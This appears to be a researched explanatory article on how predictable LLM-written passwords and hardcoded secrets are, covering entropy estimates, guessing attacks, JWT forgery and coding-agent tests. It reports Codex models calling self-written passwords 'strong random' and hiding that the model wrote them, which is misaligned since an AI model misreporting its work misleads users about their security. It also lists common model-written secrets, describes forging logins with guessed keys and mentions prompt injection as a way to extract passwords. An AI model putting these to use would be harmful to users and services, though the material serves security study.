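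Guo and colleagues objected that a single string still carries the model's biases, and proposed using two strings. The model writes two 16-character strings, shuffles each one and compares them position by position. It writes a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code number and a 0 otherwise. If both strings share the same biases, each is equally likely to have the higher number at any position, so the 1s and 0s should be nearly even, apart from ties, which count as 0. The model then turns the 16 digits into a number between 0 and 1. In tests on five models and five distributions, this method matched the target distribution most closely in 24 of 25 cases.

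These methods are useful for games and simulations, but they don't make a chatbot a good password generator. A fair three-way choice needs only 1.58 bits of entropy, which even a badly biased string may contain, but a random 16-character password needs about 98 bits. Adding, shuffling and comparing can spread the existing unpredictability more evenly, but a fixed calculation can't create more of it. The 16 binary digits in the two-string method have at most 65,536 possible values, so a password based on them alone would be very weak even if every value were equally likely.

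A string can also be complex but predictable. Misaki and Akiba had a model write a series of strings at a temperature of 0, and the longer the model reasoned, the more complex the strings became, by measures based on how well they compress. This is useful for their purposes, but such a string would be unsafe as a password because an attacker who ran the same model with the same prompt could get the same string.

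### A secure password from an uneven model

Irregular concluded that LLMs are made to produce predictable, plausible text, "which is incompatible with secure password generation". This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot for a password, but it is too strong as a general principle, because a generator can use very uneven probabilities for each character and still be secure.

*Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)* (Clements, 2015) describes a way to generate passwords with a Markov chain. A Markov chain, a very simple relative of a language model, predicts each character from the one or few before it. Clements built one from *A Tale of Two Cities* by counting which characters follow each pair of letters. The pair "ca" occurs 1,397 times in the novel and is followed by "r" 278 times.

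The program starts with 56 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and uses them up as it writes. It arranges the possible next characters in a Huffman tree, a structure from data compression that gives common characters short codes and rare ones long codes. After "ca", the letter r has a two-bit code, l has a three-bit code and c has a six-bit code. The program reads random bits until they match a code, writes that character and moves on to the next pair of letters. One result was `The cusay is wither?" t`.

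The letters in such a password are far from uniform, since r follows "ca" a quarter of the time and c only once in 64. But every sequence of 56 bits gives a different password, so all 2⁵⁶ passwords are equally likely. An attacker who has the novel and the program gains nothing from knowing that r is common. Clements assumed attackers would have the text.

Clements's scheme needs a longer password than random characters do to hold the same number of random bits. The example password has 23 characters for its 56 bits, or about 2.4 bits per character, which is close to the estimate for Claude's first character at a temperature of 1.0. Nine random characters from a set of 77 would have given the same 56 bits. The scheme lengthens the password when the text is predictable, because predictable text uses up few random bits. A chatbot stops after about 16 characters however little randomness has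 gone into them. At Claude's estimated 27 bits per 16 characters, a password would need about 58 characters to reach 98 bits, assuming the later characters were no easier to predict.

A password generator should make every whole password equally likely. Clements mentions a 1993 US government standard for generating pronounceable passwords, which researchers broke because it produced some passwords more often than others. Claude has the same flaw in a far more extreme form, producing one string more often than any other.

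Fifty-six bits was a target for services that use slow hashes. Against a fast hash, an attacker making ten billion guesses per second would need about six weeks on average, so a password for general use should start from more bits. A program could in principle replace the Dickens tables with a language model's probabilities and get more readable text with the same guarantee. The program would have to supply the random bits itself and control every draw, which a person typing "Please generate a password" into a chatbot can't do.

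## How many guesses the passwords would withstand

Irregular estimated the passwords' entropy in two ways, because OpenAI reveals some of GPT-5.2's probabilities and Anthropic reveals none of Claude's. It got about 27 bits by counting characters in the 50 Claude Opus 4.6 passwords, and about 20 bits from the probabilities behind a single GPT-5.2 password. Because the models and methods differ, the figures are not a range for one password, and they don't show that GPT-5.2's passwords are easier to guess. An attacker with only a few guesses would do far better against Claude's.

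### Counting characters in Claude's passwords

The counting method treats a character's share of a position as its probability, which gives the 2.08 bits for Claude's first character. Irregular repeated the calculation for every position and added up the results. Doing the same sum from the published list gives 27.4 bits, against 98 for random characters:

| Position | Most common character | Its share | Entropy in bits |
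|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `G` | 52% | 2.08 |
| 2 | `7` | 92% | 0.48 |
| 3 | `$` | 66% | 1.10 |
| 4 | `k` | 60% | 1.61 |
| 5 | `L` | 60% | 1.34 |
| 6 | `9` | 92% | 0.48 |
| 7 | `#` | 62% | 1.32 |
| 8 | `m` | 60% | 2.02 |
| 9 | `Q` | 70% | 1.51 |
| 10 | `2` | 76% | 1.43 |
| 11 | `&` | 50% | 2.10 |
| 12 | `x` | 54% | 2.39 |
| 13 | `P` | 44% | 2.85 |
| 14 | `4` | 60% | 2.39 |
| 15 | `!` | 60% | 2.28 |
| 16 | `w` | 61% | 2.04 |

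(Some passwords have only 14 or 15 characters, so the last two rows leave out those that are too short.)

Adding up the entropy of each position is only correct if the characters are independent of one another, and those in Claude's passwords are not. The second character has 0.48 bits of entropy by itself, but in this list the first character always determines it, so it adds nothing to the total. A 7 follows G, k, g, x and j, a $ follows T, and a 9 follows K.

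The most common characters at each position in the table form Claude's most frequent password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`. If the positions were independent, the chance of getting that string would be the product of the sixteen shares, or about one in 1,900, but Claude wrote it in 18 of 50 conversations.

The correct sum for a whole password is:

H(password) = H(1st character) + H(2nd, given the 1st) + H(3rd, given the first two) + …

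Knowing the earlier characters can't make the next one less predictable on average, so leaving out the "given" parts can only make the total too high.

The small sample, by contrast, makes the estimate too low, because rare characters may not turn up in 50 passwords. In a sample this small, even a perfect generator would score only about 5.0 bits per position instead of 6.13, or about 80 bits over 16 positions. Claude's 27 bits should therefore be compared with 80, which is still far higher. The effect on Claude's total is smaller because it uses so few characters at each position. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment for small samples, adds about 1.5 bits.

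Ignoring the dependence between characters is the bigger error. If Claude's most common password really has a 36% share, the total entropy is 0.94 bits plus 64% of the entropy of the other passwords. For the total to reach 27 bits, the others would need about 41 bits. But three strings each appeared twice among the 32 other passwords, and if Claude had drawn those evenly from 2⁴¹ possibilities, the chance of even one repeat would have been about one in four billion. The repeats make a total below 27 bits much more likely, but they don't prove it, because a few moderately common passwords and a long tail of rare ones could produce them and still have fairly high entropy.

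Counting whole passwords avoids the dependence problem. One string with a 36% share, three with 4% each and 26 with 2% each give an entropy of about 4.0 bits. This figure is probably too low, because the entropy measured from 50 passwords cannot exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, however good the generator. Gemini 3 Flash's 50 passwords are all different, so they reach that maximum, just as 50 strings from a password manager would, even though they follow obvious patterns.

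A larger sample allows a higher measured entropy, up to 7.6 bits for 200 passwords if all are different. GitGuardian found that only 35% of its 200 Claude Opus 4.6 passwords were unique. If that means about 70 different strings, the entropy within the sample was at most 6.1 bits.

### Reading GPT-5.2's probabilities

OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities (logprobs) for the five most likely tokens at each step. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a logprob of −0.77 is a probability of e^−0.77, or about 46.3%. Irregular asked GPT-5.2 for a password with logprobs turned on, and the first one in the reply was `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`. Each character was a separate token, so the researchers could see the probability of each character.

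Lowercase v had a 46.3% probability of being the first character. The capital V that GPT-5.2 wrote was tied for second with m. All characters outside the five most likely had a combined probability of 18.7%, and Irregular counted them as a single sixth option. The entropy of those six options is 2.19 bits.

Grouping the remainder like this makes the estimate too low because it ignores uncertainty about which unlisted character appears. Spreading the 18.7% evenly over the other 65 characters in Irregular's set would give the first character the maximum possible entropy, about 3.3 bits. That is still little more than half of the 6.13 bits of a uniform choice. The grouping matters less at positions where the five listed characters have nearly all the probability.

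Most of the later characters had less than 1 bit of entropy each. Irregular reports the lowest entropy, 0.004 bits, for the fifteenth character, which was a 2 with a probability of 99.7%. These figures are inconsistent, because a 99.7% chance of one character and a 0.3% chance of another gives about 0.03 bits. An entropy of 0.004 bits would be right for a probability of 99.97%, or Irregular may have left the unlikely characters out of the calculation. The difference is too small to affect the total, which was about 20 bits for the 20 characters. Random characters would have given more than 120 bits.

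Irregular cautions that 20 bits is only an estimate because each character depends on the earlier ones. The method accounts for this dependence, since the model computes each probability given the earlier characters, but it follows only one password. If GPT-5.2 had started with v, the later probabilities would have been different, and so would the sum. Averaging the sum over many passwords would give a good estimate of the model's entropy, but the sum for a single password could be well above or below it.

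Probability readings can vary widely. The letter v had a 46.3% probability of being the first character in this run, yet 44 of the 50 passwords (88%) in the main GPT-5.2 list begin with it. The main test's temperature of 0.7, which favours likely characters, may explain part of the gap, as may the wording of the reply before the password.

In *The science of guessing* (2012), a study of almost 70 million Yahoo users' passwords, Bonneau objects to speaking of a single password's entropy, because entropy is a property of a whole distribution. A single password has a surprisal, which is minus log₂ of its probability. Two passwords from the same generator can have very different surprisals, and an attacker will reach the one with the lower surprisal first.

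Irregular converts its 20 bits into about a million guesses, which assumes about a million equally likely passwords. However, the main list of 50 passwords contains one identical pair. If 2²⁰ passwords were equally likely, only about one such list in 860 would contain a match. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of GPT-5.2's passwords are much more common than one in a million.

### Why an average is the wrong measure

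An attacker who knows the probabilities will try the likeliest password first, then the next likeliest, and so on. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that the average number of guesses this takes is at least:

2^H / 4 + 1

where H is the Shannon entropy and is at least 2 bits. For 20 bits this is about 262,000 guesses, and for 27 bits about 34 million. Massey also proved that entropy sets no useful upper limit, because the average can be as large as you like even when the entropy is close to zero.

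Entropy is a less conservative measure than that suggests, because the average number of guesses is itself misleading. In Bonneau's example, more than twenty of RockYou's 32 million users seem to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords, and these alone raise the average for the leaked passwords to at least 2¹⁰⁶ guesses. That doesn't mean the typical RockYou password was safe. The average includes guesses that real attackers would never make, since they take the easy accounts and give up on the rest.

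If Claude could write only the 30 different strings in its list, an attacker would need about 10 guesses on average, but the first guess would succeed 36% of the time.

Min-entropy measures how likely the first guess is to succeed. It is minus log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome, so the top string's 36% share gives about 1.5 bits. The 95% confidence interval for that share, 24% to 50%, corresponds to about 2.1 to 1.0 bits. In the separate Claude sample that Irregular gave to Sky News, the top string had a 20% share, which gives 2.3 bits.

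Security engineers already use this measure, called min-entropy, for random number generators. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sonmez, Barker and colleagues, 2018) sets out the US standard for the unpredictable sources that supply seeds to such generators. Kelsey, a co-author, explained in a presentation that a value has h bits of min-entropy if nobody can guess it with a probability above 2^−h. By this measure, the Claude passwords in the main test were harder to guess than the result of one coin toss but easier than the results of three.

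Min-entropy is also easier to estimate from a small sample, because it depends only on the probability of the most common password. Bonneau found that Shannon entropy can't be estimated for people's passwords with any realistic sample. Even in the Yahoo sample, 42.5% of passwords appeared only once, and a larger sample would have kept finding new ones. The most common Yahoo password made up 1.08% of the sample, or about 6.5 bits of min-entropy. So one guess at a password from this Claude test was about 33 times as likely to succeed as one guess at a Yahoo user's. The comparison favours the attacker guessing Claude's password, because it assumes they know which model and prompt produced it.

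Bonneau also proposes measures for attackers who get more than one guess. One takes the share of accounts that a fixed number of guesses would open and calculates how many equally likely passwords would give the same result. Claude's four most common strings make up 24 of the 50, or 48%, so four guesses would succeed about as often as they would against eight equally likely passwords, or 3.1 bits. This figure is less reliable than the min-entropy because three of the four strings appeared only twice.

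### From bits to time

The table below shows the average time needed to guess a password from a set of equally likely ones under three sets of conditions. The fast hash allows 10 billion guesses per second, and the slow hash allows 10,000 per second, Wheeler's figure. The login allows 100 guesses a day and never locks the account. These rates are assumptions, since Irregular gives none.

| Entropy | Fast hash | Slow hash | Login with 100 guesses a day |
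|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits (GPT-5.2 estimate) | 0.05 milliseconds | 52 seconds | 14 years |
| 27 bits (Claude estimate) | 7 milliseconds | 1.9 hours | 1,800 years |
| 98 bits (16 random characters) | 500 billion years | 500 million billion years | far longer still |

Irregular's claim that a standard computer could crack a 27-bit password in seconds is correct if, as Irregular assumes, the attack is offline and against a simple hash. At 10 million guesses per second, a modest rate for such a hash, cracking the password takes about 7 seconds on average. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, told Sky News that "even old computers can crack them in a relatively short amount of time", which is also reasonable for stolen hashes.

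Switching from the fast hash to the slow one makes each guess take a million times as long, which adds the equivalent of about 20 bits of entropy. This helps, but here it only lengthens the attack from milliseconds to minutes or hours. One processor core could try all 30 strings from Claude's list in 0.3 seconds, at Wheeler's figure of 10 milliseconds per guess.

The times also assume that the attacker can list the likely passwords in roughly the right order. To find Claude's most common password, the attacker only needs to ask Claude for a password a few times. Covering a hundred million less common passwords would take a program that imitates the model's patterns, and a poor imitation would waste many guesses.

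Services can protect even a very predictable password from an offline attack. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* recommends that they run each password hash through a further step using a secret key, and store that key separately. A thief who has the hashes but not the key can't test guesses, so even the password Claude generated most often would be as safe from this attack as a random string until the key leaked too.

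### When a login limit is not enough

Passwords can normally be much weaker when the number of guesses is limited, a difference that NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* describes as significant. If GPT-5.2 were equally likely to choose any of 2²⁰ passwords, 100 guesses would succeed about once in 10,500 attacks. Limits vary widely. In *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), a user asked ARIN, the registry that manages internet addresses in North America, to stop locking accounts after five failed attempts and to move closer to NIST's upper limit of 100.

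Limiting a login to five or 100 guesses offers little protection if a few passwords make up much of a model's output. *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) shows mathematically that when a login allows only a few attempts, the relevant measure is min-entropy, given what the attacker already knows. Here, knowing which model wrote the password would help the attacker. But an attacker who knew only that it came from one of the three models in the main test, each equally likely, would still succeed about 12% of the time by guessing Claude's most common password.

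The list also suggests roughly what share of Claude's other passwords an attacker could guess. The fraction of a sample that appeared only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next password will be new. In Claude's sample, 26 of the 50 passwords (52%) appeared only once, so the 30 listed strings should cover about 48% of new passwords produced under the same conditions. In a small check, four of Irregular's ten passwords at a temperature of 1.0 were in the main list.

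Thirty guesses fit within a limit of 100. The same method gives only about 4% for the 49 different GPT-5.2 passwords and close to zero for Gemini's 50. Guessing at a live login is therefore a serious worry for Claude's passwords from this test, but much less of a worry for the other two models' passwords unless the attacker has a better list than the published one.

GitGuardian warns that predictable passwords in code can enable "efficient online enumeration", meaning guessing at a live service. The attacker would need a reason to suspect that an AI wrote the password and a rough idea of how someone asked for it, because the passwords a model produces most often differ between samples. For example, guessing `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` would have matched none of GitGuardian's own Claude Opus passwords. An attacker could collect the most frequent passwords from several model versions and prompts, but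 trying them would use up more of the attempts the service permits.

### What the strength meters reported

KeePass's rating of about 100 bits for a Claude password is 73 bits above Irregular's estimate, so it overstates the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 10²². The error is far greater for the password Claude generates most often, which an attacker may guess on the first try. The cracking times from zxcvbn ("centuries") and Sky News's checker (129 million trillion years) also rely on too many guesses. Changing the assumed guess rate wouldn't fix this, because an attacker who tries the right password first needs only one second even at one guess per second.

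Length rules don't detect the problem either. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password that is the only protection on an account, and 45 of Claude's 50 passwords meet that minimum. NIST also requires services to check new passwords against a blocklist of common, expected or leaked ones, which could include the passwords Claude generates most often. But the check compares whole passwords, so it would miss near-copies, as a popularity count would.

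## Coding agents and AI browsers that choose passwords unasked

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files and runs commands for a developer. Databases and web services usually need passwords or keys before they will run, so an agent asked to set up a database often has to supply one, and it may write the characters itself. The developer may never learn that the job involved a password, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a password knows where it came from.

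A chatbot without tools can only write text, but an agent with command-line access doesn't have to make up a password itself. It can run `openssl rand -base64 18`, which uses OpenSSL, a widely installed cryptography toolkit, to print 24 characters containing 144 random bits.

### Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and Codex

Irregular asked several coding agents for a password and checked whether they ran a secure generator. The study names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, Cursor and Antigravity, but gives separate results only for the first three. It includes no counts, so its word "typically" could mean 60% of runs or 95%.

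Claude Code with Opus 4.5 typically wrote the password itself, although it sometimes ran `openssl rand`. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that the request was simple and needed no tools. Its reply gave the user the password without indicating how the agent had made it.

With Opus 4.6, Claude Code typically ran `openssl rand` or something similar when the prompt was "Please generate a password", but it wrote the password itself when the researchers changed "generate" to "suggest". Gemini-CLI, which in practice was using Gemini 3 Flash, was sensitive to that word in the same way. Irregular doesn't explain why. Perhaps "generate" appears near commands more often in training text, while people ask for suggestions of names and phrases, which a model can answer directly.

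These two agents produced good passwords only when they ran a command, since the same models had written heavily patterned ones in the main chat test.

Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure random source, but several times it wrote the password without running any tool, and its reasoning described the result as a "strong random password". This happened at the "xhigh" setting, which makes the model reason at great length before it answers.

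The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did the same. In one run, the password in its reasoning differed from the one in its reply, which suggests that the model wrote a second password instead of copying the first. In another, it planned in its reasoning to generate the password "locally, without external tools" and to confirm with the user, but then asked only about the length and character types. Although generating a password locally is good advice for a program with a secure random source, here it meant that the language model would write the password, and the question didn't mention this.

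### Passwords that come with another task

Most developers don't ask an agent for a password by itself, and Irregular also tried requests involving MariaDB, a popular open-source database. When asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server", some agents, which it doesn't name, often generated a password securely. But when asked to set up a MariaDB server and then configure a root user, they could use an LLM-generated password for that account, which has full control of the database.

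Developers who write "secure" in a prompt are probably the most likely to check the result, so other developers are at greater risk. Asking for security doesn't always work, though. For *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications*, a tester at the software company Infinum told Gemini Pro to build a resource-sharing site and implement every feature securely, but the site still contained predictable secrets.

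Irregular gives four examples of files in which agents had left passwords or keys of their own:

- A Docker Compose file, which lists the services in an application and their settings, gave a MariaDB root user the password `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`.
- A Python web service contained the access key `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`.
- A script for setting up a secure PostgreSQL database used `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`.
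- A settings file for Redis, another database, included an initial password and a comment telling the developer to change it before using it in production.

The first password has no symbols but otherwise resembles the ones Claude wrote in chat. All 16 characters are different, and no two adjacent characters are of the same type. It also contains `K9mP2v`. One of the Claude passwords that Sky News printed, `K9#mP2$vL5nQ8@xR`, begins with the same six characters if its symbols are removed. Irregular doesn't identify the agent that generated the first password.

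The access key looks like a random hexadecimal number, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. But its last 24 characters alternate between digits and letters, which would happen in only about 1 in 18 million random hexadecimal strings of that length. The PostgreSQL password is much more obvious because it is two words with digits in place of some letters, followed by a year. Irregular points out that a reviewer should catch it if anyone reviews the code.

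In the Python service and the PostgreSQL script, the secret in the file is a fallback that the program uses only if the operator has not supplied a value outside the code. This is convenient for testing but risky afterwards, because if the operator forgets to supply a value, the service starts without an error and uses the secret that the agent wrote.

Ordinary software tests won't reveal the problem, because a predictable password works as well as a random one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 "silent failures" in the work of AI agents and classified ten of them as hardcoded secrets, meaning passwords or keys written directly into the code. The login code around these secrets was often correct, so they were particularly easy to overlook when checking whether the program worked.

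### The same secrets in thousands of applications

A much larger collection of AI-written secrets appeared three months before Irregular's study. Security researcher Bogdan Calin had language models write 20,656 web applications for Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), then looked for weaknesses in them. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

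Calin explained the method in an interview for Invicti's *20,000 Apps Under the Sea* (2025). He had several models list technologies, requirements and themes (such as money management), then combined items from the lists into many different prompts. He also varied the temperature, because models otherwise tend to produce the same few applications. The prompts asked for "production-ready" software. Generating the applications took about two days, and analysing them took much longer.

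The models returned each file's contents as text, and Calin's program saved them. The models had no command line on which to run `openssl rand`, so the results don't show how often a coding agent would choose a secure generator. The models could still have written code that creates a key when the application is first installed, or that stops the application from starting without one.

The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%, and several models used it. Each model also had its own common secrets. GPT-5's most common was `supersecretjwt`, while Claude Sonnet often wrote `your-secret-key-change-it-in-production`. Many applications also came with ready-made accounts, such as admin@example.com with the password "password".

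Calin noticed that newer models sometimes put the application's name or subject into the secret, as in `cooking-site-key-change-in-production`. This makes exact repeats rarer but adds little protection, because an attacker can see what the site is about.

Infinum's tester found similar strings in configuration files that Gemini Pro had written, including `dev-key-change-in-prod-982374` and `change_this_to_something_long_and_random_12345`. He suggested that an attacker could collect such strings from several models and try them on many AI-built applications.

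Anyone who reads `supersecretkey` can see that it is a bad key, and many of the other secrets contain an instruction to replace them, so they are dangerous when nobody reads the file. Claude's complex-looking passwords, such as `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, could get past even a careful reviewer.

Calin attributes the repeated secrets to example code in the training data. This is very plausible for phrases like "change in production", which programmers have long written in sample files. However, he inferred it from the applications and did not trace the strings to particular training documents.

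Invicti sells a security scanner and added these secrets to the list it checks, so the company benefits from the finding. But Calin published the applications for download, so other researchers can check the count. He also reported that the models' code was better than he had expected in other respects, with far fewer common flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

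### How a known signing key lets an outsider forge logins

Many of the secrets in Calin's applications were signing keys. When a user logs in, many web applications send the browser a token to include with later requests, so that the user doesn't have to enter the password each time. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which has a header, a payload and a signature. The payload contains details such as the user's number and role. Anyone who has the token can read the payload.

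The signature is there to stop anyone changing those details. In the application Calin attacked, it was:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, header + "." + payload)

HMAC-SHA256 hashes a message together with a secret key. When the browser returns the token, the application repeats the calculation and accepts the token only if the signatures match. A user who changes "customer" to "admin" in the payload can't produce the matching signature without the key.

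Calin demonstrated the attack on RestoOrder Pro, a restaurant-ordering application that GPT-5 had written with the key `supersecretjwt`. He logged in as a customer, decoded his token, changed the role to "admin" and signed the altered token with that key. He then replaced the original token in his browser with the altered one and reached the administrator's dashboard, where he could manage orders and menu items.

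An attacker can find the key without seeing the source code. Any token from an ordinary account contains the message and its signature, so the attacker can try one key after another on their own computer until the signature matches. Calin said that Invicti's scanner checks tokens against a list of tens of thousands of secrets, which a modern computer can get through in a fraction of a second.

As with other offline attacks, limiting login attempts doesn't help. An attacker who guesses a signing key may be able to impersonate any user of the application, including its administrators, while a guessed password usually opens one account.

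### Predictable, hardcoded and leaked secrets

A secret is predictable if an attacker could guess it from knowing how people or models tend to choose secrets. It is hardcoded if it is in the source code or a configuration file, and leaked if someone unauthorized has obtained it. `supersecretjwt` was both predictable and hardcoded in RestoOrder Pro, and would have been dangerous even if the file containing it had stayed private.

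The faults can also occur separately. A password that Claude suggests for someone's email account is predictable, though it may never appear in code. When an agent pastes a key from `openssl rand` into a source file, the key is hardcoded, but nobody can guess it. If the developer publishes the file, anyone who reads it will have the key, despite its 144 random bits.

Statistics about hardcoded and leaked secrets therefore don't measure how often agents write predictable ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found signs of hardcoded credentials in 0.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from coding agents and 2.2% of those from people. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% each for Codex and Cursor.

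GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reported leaked secrets in 3.2% of the public code changes that developers made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub, the code-sharing site. GitGuardian cautioned against blaming the tool alone, because developers remain in control.

Claude Code's rate is above the human or general rate in both comparisons, but its users may also work on projects that need more keys. Cloud companies generated many of the leaked keys securely, and developers then published them by mistake. GitGuardian searched separately for passwords that fit the models' patterns, which is a better way to find predictable ones.

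### AI browsers and new accounts

Irregular's last example of this behaviour came from ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser whose AI agent can operate websites for the user. While registering a new account on the discussion site Hacker News, Atlas used a password that the GPT model had written. Ordinary browsers have long offered to generate a random password at this step. Irregular shows only one registration and doesn't report how often Atlas does this.

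Atlas is an early example of the account-creating agents that worry Schneier. People who would never ask a chatbot for a password could end up with an LLM-generated one when an agent creates an account for them, perhaps without ever seeing it.

Schneier added that authenticating autonomous agents involves deeper problems, but did not list them. A reader of his blog described one that a better password generator wouldn't solve. If a password becomes part of the text a model processes, an attacker may later extract it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

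Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the company prohibits its browser agent from creating accounts in any permission mode. If the restriction works as described, the agent has no need to choose a password for a new account.

Other recent changes concern existing passwords. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* describes how the password manager 1Password can fill in a login without showing Claude the password. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work gained its own sign-in form on 25 August 2026. The user types the password there, and OpenAI says the model never sees it. Both features reduce the risk of exposing a password, but neither determines how an agent chooses a new one.

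### Whether newer agents use a secure generator

Claude Code's behaviour improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, at least for the word "generate". Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Irregular's agent tests on later models, and the companies don't seem to have announced that their agents now use a secure generator by default. Tests of AI-written code provide some indirect evidence.

An agent also has to choose the right generator. For *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude for code to generate passwords for new cloud accounts. Both used Python's `random` module, which is not designed for security because someone who sees enough of its output can work out the rest. Trail of Bits warned that the module takes its starting value from the clock, which would let an attacker list every possible password,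 but Python normally uses the operating system's random source instead, so this attack is harder than the firm suggested.

The 2024 result is weak evidence about current models, but the mistake is easy to miss. In March 2026, a commenter on Schneier's post argued that LLMs create perfect passwords with tools, and said his had used `rand()` and `openssl rand`. `openssl rand` is secure, but functions called `rand()` generally aren't.

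In April 2026, Amplifying compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with Codex, running GPT-5.4. Each agent built a web application six times from prompts that specified the features but not how to secure them. To make salts for password hashes, Codex wrote code that called Python's `secrets` module, which is designed for security, while Claude Code wrote code that used a function from the bcrypt library.

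Those are good choices, but a program needs a new salt for every user, so the agent has to write code that generates one. A database needs only one root password, which an agent can type into a file, so an agent that handles salts correctly may still make up passwords itself.

The closest later test is Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), which the monitoring and security company published in August. Its researcher gave Claude with Sonnet 5, Cursor with Composer 2.5 and Codex with GPT-5.5 the same prompt, which asked for a document-sharing site with logins and signed tokens. Each agent built the site once in its default mode and once in plan mode, in which it proposes a plan before writing code.

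The site that Cursor built in plan mode used `dev-secret-change-me` as its signing key if the operator supplied none, and it did not check for this at startup. Datadog called this the most serious flaw in the experiment, since anyone who guessed the key could log in as an administrator. Irregular had found the same kind of fallback, and the key is much like the ones in Calin's applications. Cursor's default-mode site also had a setup script that gave one account the password `user123`.

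The other agents did better on this point in at least some versions. The site Codex built in default mode took the details of its first administrator account from settings the operator supplied. The site Claude built in plan mode checked its settings strictly and avoided insecure defaults.

Six sites from one prompt are too few to estimate a rate for any agent. Datadog also relied partly on a Claude code-review tool running Sonnet 5, the model that had written two of the six sites, so the ranking of the agents deserves some caution. The fallback key is less open to dispute because Datadog published the code, which shows that at least one agent in use in mid-2026 could still leave a guessable signing key in a finished application.

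## Other tests, and how many such passwords are in public code

Almost ten months before Irregular's study, the security company Kaspersky (2025) warned people not to ask AI for passwords. Its data scientist Alexey Antonov had generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek, then tested their strength with an algorithm he had developed in 2024. The algorithm classified 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's as too weak to withstand a skilled attacker.

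Antonov's algorithm rates each password by itself, whereas Irregular compared passwords that one model generated in separate conversations, so the results can't be compared directly. An algorithm that doesn't account for the patterns in Claude's passwords could easily pass `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, as the strength meters did with similar strings. The two-thirds of ChatGPT passwords that passed Antonov's test were therefore not necessarily safe.

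Antonov also complained that 26% of ChatGPT's passwords, 29% of DeepSeek's and 32% of Llama's lacked digits or symbols. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random passwords often lack one or the other too. With Irregular's set of 70 characters, about 36% of random 12-character passwords and 22% of random 16-character ones have no digit or no symbol. By contrast, all 150 published passwords from Irregular's test contain both.

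Kaspersky sells a password manager and recommends it in the same announcement. The announcement doesn't include the prompt, model versions or list of passwords, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Its finding that these models often wrote weak passwords is still believable, since independent researchers later found the same thing by other methods.

### Academic tests with more favourable results

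Some academic studies have concluded that LLMs write strong passwords. In *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure*, Atzori, Calò and colleagues gave six models personal details such as a user's name, city and date of birth, and asked for passwords that were easy to remember but did not directly contain those details. PassBERT, a program that guesses a particular person's passwords, guessed only 22 of the 25,000 passwords.

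PassBERT starts its guesses from the same person's leaked passwords. The researchers had no real leaks for their 100 users, so they supplied weak passwords that another program had built from each user's details. The result shows that the models' passwords were hard to guess from those weak passwords, but not how well they would resist an attacker who had collected other passwords from the same models. The models were also old, including ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0.

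For *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens* (2026), Paker, Ozdel and Kasneci asked 15 people to make up passwords for eight fictional websites. GPT-4o and DeepSeek then suggested stronger versions, which had higher entropy than the originals. But the researchers calculated entropy from each password by itself, so their scores have the same limitation as a strength meter's.

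The participants kept their own password in 79 of 120 cases and chose one suggested by GPT-4o or DeepSeek in 20. After a five-minute break, they picked out their own password from five options 95% of the time, but recognised the GPT-4o and DeepSeek ones only 11 times out of 20. These numbers are small, and the participants didn't have a password manager.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did find repetition when they asked seven models for a random four-digit PIN, 50 times each in English and in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept returning the same PIN in both languages, while most of the other models varied theirs.

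The scores from that test should be read with caution. Zheng and colleagues define a randomness score that compares the measured entropy with the maximum for 10,000 possible PINs. Fifty PINs could score at most 0.42, even if all were different, yet they report scores up to 0.99. They may have used another scale for this test. The finding of a repeated PIN doesn't depend on the scores, and it fits Claude's behaviour in the password tests.

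### GitGuardian's 8,000 passwords

In 2026, GitGuardian ran the largest follow-up to Irregular's study. The researcher was Gaëtan Ferry, according to the security news site SecuritySenses. He collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models from 11 providers and confirmed that the bias extends well beyond Claude, GPT and Gemini.

Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, the lowest share of the models tested. The share was between 50% and 60% for Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, and 100% for the GPT-5 family.

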